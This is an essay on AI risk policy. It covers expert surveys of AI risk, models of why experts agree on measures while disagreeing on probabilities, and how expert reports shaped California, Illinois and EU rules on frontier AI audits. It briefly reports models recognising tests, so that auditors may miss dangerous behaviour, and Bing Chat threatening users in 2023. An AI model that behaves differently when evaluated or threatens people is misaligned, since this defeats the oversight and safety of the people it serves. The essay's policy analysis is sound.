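Forecasts of the risk vary much more. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed researchers who publish AI papers four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024, with the latest results published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the analysis covers 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts asked them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%, and 49% gave less than 10%.

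The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the May and June 2026 round, in which the panel considered catastrophes where AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

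The experts behind these medians disagreed a lot. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. One question from 2025 was whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%, presumably meaning at least 81% and at most 30%.

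*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round of AI Impacts' survey, which included 2,778 researchers. They disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that society should give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority.

### Agreement on who should act

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 risks, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and each rated only the risks they knew about.

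The experts estimated the probability that each risk would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Their average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if nobody introduced new safeguards. But the experts "diverge sharply" in their estimates, even after two chances to revise them. When each expert chose their three greatest concerns, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists.

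The experts agreed much more about who should act. For most risks, they reached consensus that the developers of general-purpose AI bear a high or primary responsibility. Saeri and colleagues counted answers as a consensus only when at least 90% were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% matched it exactly.

An expert who thinks an AI-assisted attack unlikely and one who thinks it probable can both name the developer as responsible. Their agreement does not settle what the developer should do. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. They nevertheless conclude from their findings that "urgent, concrete action" is needed through instruments such as regulation, liability and mandatory insurance. The survey does not show whether the experts agree with that conclusion, though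 they may well do so.

They did ask the experts to imagine that governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities then fell from about 22% to 12%. This suggests the experts expect sensible measures to help. However, they had to assume that the measures were worth their cost, which is what a government would most need to find out. Different experts may also have imagined different measures.

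### Who answered and what nobody asked

Experts agree on measures while disagreeing about risk partly because the surveys asked different people. Schuett and colleagues chose experts with a record in AGI safety and governance, who probably already thought that companies should take precautions. AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 authors, regardless of their interest in safety. If Schuett and colleagues had sent their 50 statements to those authors, they might have found less agreement.

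Survey results also depend on who chooses to reply. Field and colleagues interviewed 14% of the people they invited, and about 10% of the authors AI Impacts contacted responded. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that critics underrate the method because of misunderstandings. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about its dangers, though a low response rate does not prove that the answers are biased.

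Abstract wording may also raise the level of agreement, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that it did in their survey. Nearly everyone wanted third-party audits, but one respondent may have imagined a week of outside testing and another a team of inspectors with access to the company's records. Respondents also had little time to think about such details. They took a median of 11 minutes, which allows about 15 seconds per rating, or less if they spent any time on the definitions and the other questions.

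Forecasting questions have similar problems. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they put the date at 2098. A 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that some of the disagreement between surveys comes from their wording. titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel probably misread one long and complex question. The institute changed the question's wording but maintained that its main findings stood.

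In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Both policies are far more burdensome than an audit, so the result is some evidence against the idea that experts agree only on measures that impose little burden. But slowing and stopping are very different policies, and a majority for the two combined need not be a majority for either.

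Respondents can also agree more easily when they don't have to choose between measures. Schuett and colleagues let people strongly agree with all 50 practices, as though a company had unlimited staff and money. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 experts rated measures for effectiveness and also ranked them. The rankings showed clear disagreement, even though the ratings did not divide into opposing camps. A ranking is closer than a rating to the choice someone with a limited budget has to make, although it still leaves out what each measure costs.

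### A model of agreement

Simple arithmetic shows how experts can agree on a measure without agreeing on the risk. Let $p$ be the probability of a disaster, $L$ the loss it would cause, $r$ the share of the risk that a measure removes, and $C$ the measure's cost. The measure is worth taking when

$$pLr > C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{Lr}.$$

Suppose the loss is 1,000, measured in the same unit as the costs. A reporting rule for AI companies removes 10% of the risk and costs 0.5. A long pause in AI development removes 50% of the risk and costs 100. The table shows the expected benefit of each measure for three experts who disagree about the probability.

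| Probability of disaster | Benefit of the reporting rule (cost 0.5) | Benefit of the pause (cost 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1, worth taking | 5, not worth taking |
| 10% | 10, worth taking | 50, not worth taking |
| 50% | 50, worth taking | 250, worth taking |

The reporting rule is worth adopting for anyone who puts the probability of a disaster above 0.5%, so all three experts support it, even though one thinks a disaster is 50 times as likely as another does. The pause requires a probability above 20%, so only the most worried expert supports it. Experts can agree on a measure as long as their estimates fall on the same side of its threshold.

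The survey results can be applied to this model, though its costs are invented. In the AI Impacts survey, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25% and about 51% gave at least 10%, so somewhere between a quarter and a half were above the 20% threshold for the pause. If they all accepted the model's other numbers, that share would favour the pause and the rest would oppose it. The median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts was 2% if AI progressed slowly and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Both figures lie between the two thresholds, so someone who held that forecast would support the reporting rule and reject the pause in either case.

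The model also shows how experts who agree about the risk can disagree about what to do. Suppose two experts both put the probability at 10%, so that the pause has an expected benefit of 50. One expects the pause to do 20 in harm, because companies would use the time to improve their existing products. The other expects 200 in harm, because the pause would delay new medicines and a rival country might not pause. The first expert supports the pause and the second opposes it. Better evidence about the probability would lead them to agree only if it moved their shared estimate below 4%, where both would oppose the pause, or above 40%, where both would support it.

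They could also disagree about the loss. An expert who counts the people who would never be born if humanity died out might set $L$ a hundred times higher, which lowers the threshold for the pause from 20% to 0.2%. Forecasts can't settle that disagreement because it is about values.

Experts also disagree about $r$. If a national pause handed the lead to a less careful developer abroad, it could increase the risk, which would make $r$ negative. The most worried expert would then oppose the pause most strongly, because she would expect it to add the most risk. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed feared that certain remedies would be worse than the problem. Someone who opposes a strict measure therefore does not necessarily think AI is safe.

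### Why reporting is easy to support

The model understates the value of transparency because it includes only the risk that a measure removes directly. Reports from companies can also help a government decide whether to take a more expensive step.

Take the expert who puts the probability at 10% and rejects the pause at a cost of 100. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that companies are on a dangerous path, where the probability of disaster is 50%, and that otherwise there is no danger. If reports could show her which is true, she would support a pause only on the dangerous path. There it would bring a benefit of 250 for a cost of 100, a net gain of 150. With a one-in-five chance of that, the reports are worth

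$$0.2 \times (250 - 100) = 30$$

to her on average, even if they prevent nothing by themselves.

The expert who puts the overall probability at 1% might put the chance of the dangerous path at only one in fifty. The reports are then worth 3 to her, still six times their cost. The expert at 50% already supports the pause, but she can also gain from reports if they might show that the pause is unnecessary. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees gave much the same reason for preferring mandatory reporting to hard red lines, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had a similar reason for wanting the means to slow down.

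This holds only if the reports are accurate and timely and the government acts on them. An expert who expects officials to ignore a warning has no reason to support the reporting that would produce it. But this reasoning helps explain why both people who want strict rules later and people who hope to avoid them support transparency.

### A majority for each premise but not for the conclusion

A panel that has to issue a joint conclusion faces a further problem, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call the discursive dilemma. Suppose three experts are considering whether governments should license AI developers. They agree that governments should do so only if AI agents could soon cause a catastrophe and licensing would prevent one at an acceptable cost.

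| | AI agents could soon cause a catastrophe | Licensing would prevent one at an acceptable cost | Governments should license developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert's views are consistent. Expert B accepts the danger but thinks licensing would fail, while Expert C thinks licensing would work but sees no danger that would justify it. Two of the three accept each premise, but only Expert A accepts the conclusion. The panel therefore recommends licences if the chair asks for votes on the premises and draws the conclusion herself, but rejects them if she asks for a vote on licences.

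List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. No rule for combining individual judgements on connected questions can guarantee complete and consistent collective judgements if it gives every member equal weight, treats every question in the same way and allows members to hold any consistent combination of views. A panel therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements. It can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, but it may then recommend something that most of its members oppose. It can vote only on the conclusion, but it may then be unable to explain the result. It can also publish no view on one of the questions.

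A descriptive panel does the last of these when it makes findings but no recommendation. This keeps the contradiction out of its report, but a minister can still draw the conclusion herself. If she read that most experts expected a catastrophe and that most thought licensing would work, she could reasonably believe that most of them wanted licences, although two of the three did not. The UN panel's members do not have to endorse every point in their report, so a conclusion that depends on several points may have less support than any one of them.

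The problem gets worse as an argument gets longer. The case for spending a third of AI research budgets on safety, as set out earlier, had six premises. Suppose that 90% of experts accept each one. In the worst case, every premise is rejected by a different tenth of the experts, and the share who accept all six is

$$1 - 6 \times 0.1 = 0.4.$$

If experts rejected each premise independently, about 53% ($0.9^6$) would accept all six. In practice the same sceptics would probably reject several premises, so more people would accept all of them. Still, a recommendation that depends on many findings can have the support of barely half the experts, or fewer, even when each finding has overwhelming support.

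### Agreeing for different reasons

Experts can agree on a measure while disagreeing about the risk when any one of several reasons is enough to support it. Suppose one expert supports mandatory incident reporting because she fears loss of control, another because he worries about fraud, and a third because she wants evidence of discrimination. Each finds the other two reasons unconvincing, so a majority rejects each reason even though all three support the measure.

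These are the incompletely theorised agreements that the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in 1995. He was writing mainly about judges, who often have to decide a case together even though they disagree about the purpose of the law. They can agree on the result, and perhaps on a modest principle behind it, without agreeing on that purpose.

Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They wanted people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate with people who worry about far more capable future systems. They recommended such agreements when a disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon and a practical problem is urgent. Disinformation is one of their examples. One person may want to protect public debate because false stories are harming voters now, and another because a society that can't tell what is true will handle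 advanced AI badly, but both can support the same law. Stix and Maas also suggested shared norms for publishing research that criminals could misuse.

Stix and Maas cite historical cases as a reason to try cooperating. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete policy goals and built links with policymakers and Soviet scientists. Stix and Maas say this prepared the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost influence as a result. These cases suggest that cooperation helps, but a few examples cannot show that it caused the different outcomes.

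Stix and Maas acknowledge the drawbacks. People who agree quickly on one policy may stop discussing the underlying question and so never discover a policy that both sides would have preferred. A carelessly written agreement may also cover only a vague principle, such as that developers should act responsibly, in which case the parties have set aside their disagreement without getting a policy in return. Stix and Maas therefore want agreements to stay close to concrete measures. This is good advice, but support often falls once people can see what a measure involves.

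The main weakness of such an agreement is that it may break down when circumstances change. Because the parties never discussed their reasons, nobody knows in advance what would make one of them withdraw support. If a government saved money by limiting incident reports to catastrophic risks, the expert who wanted evidence of discrimination would have no reason to keep supporting the reports, while the expert who feared loss of control might not object.

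Experts who support a measure for the same reason can still disagree about it if its cost changes. In the model, all three experts supported the reporting rule at a cost of 0.5. If the cost rose to 5, perhaps because companies had to employ auditors, the threshold for supporting the rule would rise from 0.5% to 5%. The expert who puts the probability at 1% would then oppose the rule, even though none of the experts had changed their minds about AI.

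Forecasts change too. The median probability of extinction or a similar disaster in the AI Impacts surveys rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The respondents were not all the same people, so this doesn't show that individuals changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 its panel expected AI to have a greater impact than it had expected nine months earlier. If worry keeps growing, experts who now agree only on reporting may come to agree on stricter measures. But after a few years without a serious accident, those who supported reporting only as a precaution might decide it was no longer worth the effort.

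## What governments have taken from each kind of document

Nearly all the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2023 wanted third parties to audit powerful AI models. Suppose an official who agrees with them has to write a rule and is deciding whether her government should require independent audits of frontier AI developers. She consults the documents in turn.

| Text | What it tells her about audits | What she must still supply |
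|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Evidence and a trade-off: models increasingly recognise tests, so auditors may miss dangerous behaviour; early rules may not work, but waiting may leave society exposed | How to weigh the two errors, and the choice |
| UN panel's Preliminary Report | Evidence: without outside assessment, safety largely depends on developers' goodwill, but there is little evidence on which governance instruments work | Whether goodwill is enough |
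| Singapore Consensus | Which tests researchers still need to develop | Whether to require audits before better tests exist |
| 2026 paper on automated AI research | Options: outside evaluation before a company uses a model internally, or auditors stationed inside the company | Which option, for which companies, and from when |
| 2024 *Science* paper | A choice, with reasons: regulators should require access for auditors from the start of development | What counts as passing, and what happens to a company that fails |
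| IDAIS statements | A choice: audit frontier developers | Most of the reasons and details |
| Short public statements | That many people want governments to take AI risks seriously | Everything else |

Even with all of these texts, an official would have to decide what an auditor should examine. An auditor might test a model for dangerous abilities, or check whether the company obeys the law and its own safety rules. A company with lax rules could pass the second kind of audit with a dangerous model. Governments can also protect researchers who test models without working for the developer.

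*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, puts most weight on this last kind of scrutiny. It calls third-party risk assessment "essential" because thousands of outsiders can find problems that a company's own staff would miss. It counts evaluators under contract to a developer as a "second party", since independence requires having no commercial ties. Companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so the report recommends legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. People who commented on the draft pointed out that third-party evaluation was still immature and had no agreed standards.

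### Two ways to require an outside check

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most advanced models have qualified outsiders test them. A developer can skip these tests only if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and finds nobody, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it has to treat the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

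The developer also writes the criteria for acceptable risk, but must justify them to the EU's AI Office. The International AI Safety Report leaves that value judgement to governments, and the code largely passes it on to companies.

Illinois chose the other kind of audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's new act, SB 315. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and starts on 1 January 2028. Unlike any single request in the expert documents, the rule has all four marks of guidance (actor, act, threshold and date).

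Bommasani and colleagues would probably call this a second-party check, since the developer hires the auditor. The act still limits how much a company can hide. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), it regulates auditors' access and the publication of their results, and requires developers to cover outside evaluations of models in their safety frameworks. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which is not much for a company with revenue above $500 million.

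### Where the rules came from

A law may resemble an expert document because its drafters used the document, or because both draw on the same idea. Citations and accounts from people involved are better evidence of influence than resemblance is, though a citation may support only a minor point.

California is the best-documented case. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. An analysis by the California State Assembly quotes his objection to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He then convened an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, which published the California report in June 2025.

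The California Report on Frontier AI Policy builds directly on the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Its account of what AI can do, which risks have good evidence behind them and where experts disagree comes from that edition. It also quotes the edition's description of the evidence dilemma, and concludes that gaps in the evidence are a reason for policies that produce more of it, such as disclosure rules, access for outside researchers and incident reporting.

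Newsom signed a new law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The opening findings in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) name the expert group. In a statement published by the Governor of California (2025), Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, thanked Newsom for convening the group. A second analysis by the California State Assembly says that the bill "seeks to implement" the California report's recommendations.

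The International AI Safety Report influenced the law only indirectly. It gave the Californian experts facts and a way to describe the problem, and they worked out what to do about it. Their own report was fairly cautious. It did not argue for or against any particular legislation, and it offered principles that officials "could consider". The Assembly's analysts called these principles "recommendations", a slightly stronger term, though the experts' report does use the word "recommend" for some of its ideas.

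Bommasani and colleagues also cite the 2024 *Science* paper, for the general point that good governance requires understanding context. The citation shows that they knew the paper, but not that they took any of its proposals.

Illinois based most of its act on existing laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's and New York's laws. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that lawmakers were seeking a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. Some of the Californian experts' ideas therefore probably reached Illinois through SB 53, helped by companies that wanted the same rules in every state.

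The audit requirement has a different history, because neither California nor New York has an equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins. Bommasani and colleagues mentioned in 2025 that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills with annual third-party audits, so Illinois legislators were already discussing the idea before California passed its law. The IDAIS signatories had asked for independent audits in October 2023, but auditing is familiar from finance, so the resemblance is weak evidence that anyone in Illinois had read their statement.

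The EU code is harder to classify. Its safety chapter, one of three that the European Commission describes as separately authored, mentions neither the International AI Safety Report nor any of the main calls for action. The only outside report it mentions is a study on securing model weights by RAND, an American research institute. But Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired two of the groups that drafted the chapter, and Daniel Privitera was a vice-chair. All three had contributed to the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. In a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs write that the European Commission appointed them as independent experts to lead the drafting.

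Every developer that signs the chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. The drafters took "international approaches" into account when they chose the list, but didn't specify which. Bengio helped to lead the drafting, so he certainly influenced the code. That doesn't show that the International AI Safety Report influenced it too, because he might have worried about the same risks even if he had never chaired the report.

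Dates alone are even weaker evidence. AI companies made their safety commitments in Seoul the day after the *Science* paper appeared, and they signed the White House accord in the same month that the 2026 paper on automated AI research appeared. A causal claim in either case would need a citation or an account from someone involved in the drafting. The Californian experts did cite the voluntary Seoul commitments as an existing transparency policy in their advice to the legislature.

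The UN panel's influence on the UN's Geneva dialogue is similarly hard to show. Governments met there in July 2026, the same month the panel published its Preliminary Report. If a delegation quoted the panel, it used the findings in some sense, but it may have done so to defend a position it already held. Showing influence would require comparing what a delegation wanted before and after it read the report, or finding a negotiator who could explain the change.

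### Acting early or waiting

The evidence dilemma, whether to risk acting too early or too late, is hard to escape because AI can change faster than researchers can study it or legislators regulate it. The Californian experts quote the International AI Safety Report's warning that if governments wait, a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk.

Illinois shows how tight the timing is. Lawmakers announced the bill on 13 May 2026, and the state Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 eight days later, CNHI reported. But the first audits are not due until 2028, almost 20 months after the announcement. If the doubling time of four to seven months that the UN panel cited holds, the software tasks that AI can complete will lengthen over those 20 months between about

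$$2^{20/7} \approx 7 \quad \text{and} \quad 2^{20/4} = 32$$

times. Illinois would have started even later if it had waited for more evidence. On the other hand, auditors in 2028 will be applying a law that legislators wrote with the models of 2026 in mind.

The EU's drafters lean towards acting early. In a recital to the European Commission code, signatories recognise the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. They also agree to extrapolate from current trends when identifying risks. In 2024, Newsom leaned against early action, at least in the form of strict rules. Both positions are compatible with the International AI Safety Report.

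### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, think that demanding evidence before regulating can prevent the evidence from appearing. Much of what researchers need is inside companies, which have little reason to publish it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many have received money from the technology industry. Past experience is also a poor guide to unprecedented accidents. The space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster.

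Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these cost less and produce the missing information.

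Casper and colleagues list independent risk assessment among 15 process measures. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, none fully required it, and only China, the EU and South Korea partly required it. An audit that ends in a published report is clearly a process rule. But if a bad result can stop a company from releasing its model, the audit is part of a substantive rule, and the official would need stronger evidence that auditors can tell safe models from dangerous ones.

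They also compare calls for evidence in AI policy with past campaigns to delay regulation. In a 1965 debate on tobacco, a doctor told Congress, "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is a fair warning that interested parties can misuse a reasonable-sounding standard. It does not show that anyone asking for evidence about AI is doing so, and sometimes the evidence is missing.

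One of their main targets is a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wrote that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues found the article's proposals too vague and complained that five of its authors had not disclosed their ties to companies. Even so, Bommasani and Casper both contributed to the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussions about their paper.

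They moved closer still in the California report, which Bommasani co-wrote with several of the same people. The report cites Casper and colleagues' paper and a 2025 article by Bommasani and others to support policies that generate evidence. It counts simulations, forecasts and historical cases as evidence, and notes that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode. It also cites tobacco as a case in which companies suppressed research, but adds that AI companies need not have the same motives. Bommasani's later paper on NeurIPS also cites Casper and colleagues.

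By mid-2025, both sides supported disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, but they still differed over stricter measures. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what society already accepts from technologies such as search engines. Casper and colleagues list a similar demand by the venture capitalist Martin Casado among the arguments for delay, and note that forecasts of marginal risk will always be somewhat speculative. Marginal risk is hardest to forecast for loss of control. No search engine could escape human control, so the whole risk is marginal, and experts disagree about how large it is.

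### When waiting is worthwhile

The two positions fit together better than their authors' criticisms suggest. Suppose that a government would introduce strict licensing today if it had to decide now, but sees a 40% chance that licences are unnecessary, in which case they would waste 100 units. Waiting a year would expose society to an expected loss of 10 units. Let $q$ be the chance that a year of research would reveal whether licences are needed. Waiting is better when

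$$0.4 \times 100 \times q > 10, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > 0.25.$$

If companies keep most of their data to themselves, a government that waits a year may learn little. In that case, $q$ might be only 0.1, and the government should not wait. If mandatory audits and reports raised $q$ to 0.5, waiting would be worthwhile. The process rules that Casper and colleagues want would therefore make it more reasonable to demand strong evidence before adopting a substantive rule, as Bommasani and his co-authors do.

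The value of a purely descriptive report also depends on how transparent developers are. Bommasani and colleagues see a careful synthesis as the natural foundation for policy, and expect it to become more useful as new rules produce better data. In Casper and colleagues' view, a synthesis has the same gaps as the research it summarises. The California report cites a 2024 index on which major developers averaged only 31% for transparency about how they reduce risks. People writing a literature review can describe such a gap, but they cannot fill it without the companies' information.

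Casper and colleagues would also worry about how people use the description. A lobbyist can accurately quote the finding that evidence on loss of control is inconclusive as a reason to wait, and a regulator can quote it as a reason to require audits. The finding can still be useful to both sides, and Casper and colleagues themselves quote the interim International AI Safety Report on how hard it is to assess AI's effects on society. But because both sides can use it, a descriptive report may help whoever already has the stronger political position.

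Both sides can cite California. Newsom's demand for evidence delayed legislation by a year, and the Assembly's analysts described SB 53 as "much narrower" than SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. Meanwhile, Bommasani and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown even since their draft in March, so reassuring findings can't explain why the law became weaker. Supporters of waiting can answer that the California report gave legislators a reason to concentrate on transparency, and that evidence of danger didn't show that SB 1047 would have reduced it. They can also point out that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, became law.

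### How quickly the documents work

California's experts took facts and terms from the International AI Safety Report, whose January 2025 edition came out exactly eight months before Newsom signed SB 53. One might expect that speed from a call for action, if it worked at all, but not from a descriptive report. However, the governor had already asked for an expert report and Wiener had already written one bill, so the synthesis arrived when people were looking for one. It might have taken much longer to have any effect in a state with no legislation under way.

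Calls for action don't fit the expected pattern well either. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in May 2024, called for outside auditors with deep access, and Anthropic and OpenAI accepted independent evaluators in September 2026. If the paper contributed, it did so slowly. The break-in at Hugging Face that summer is at least as plausible a cause. Both may have mattered, since companies under pressure after an accident tend to adopt existing proposals. Ya-Qin Zhang's remark about governments' use of the IDAIS statements is testimony, but without a named regulation nobody can measure how long the statements took to have an effect.

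One well-documented chain of influence in one state is not enough to establish a general rule about speed. The available evidence may also overstate the influence of descriptive reports. A legislator can cite the International AI Safety Report without committing herself to a policy, whereas citing the Beijing red lines would invite questions about whether she wants to ban something. Even if she got an idea from a call for action, she might prefer to cite a neutral source. Calls for action could have more influence than citations show, and interviews with the people who drafted the laws would be a better way to check.
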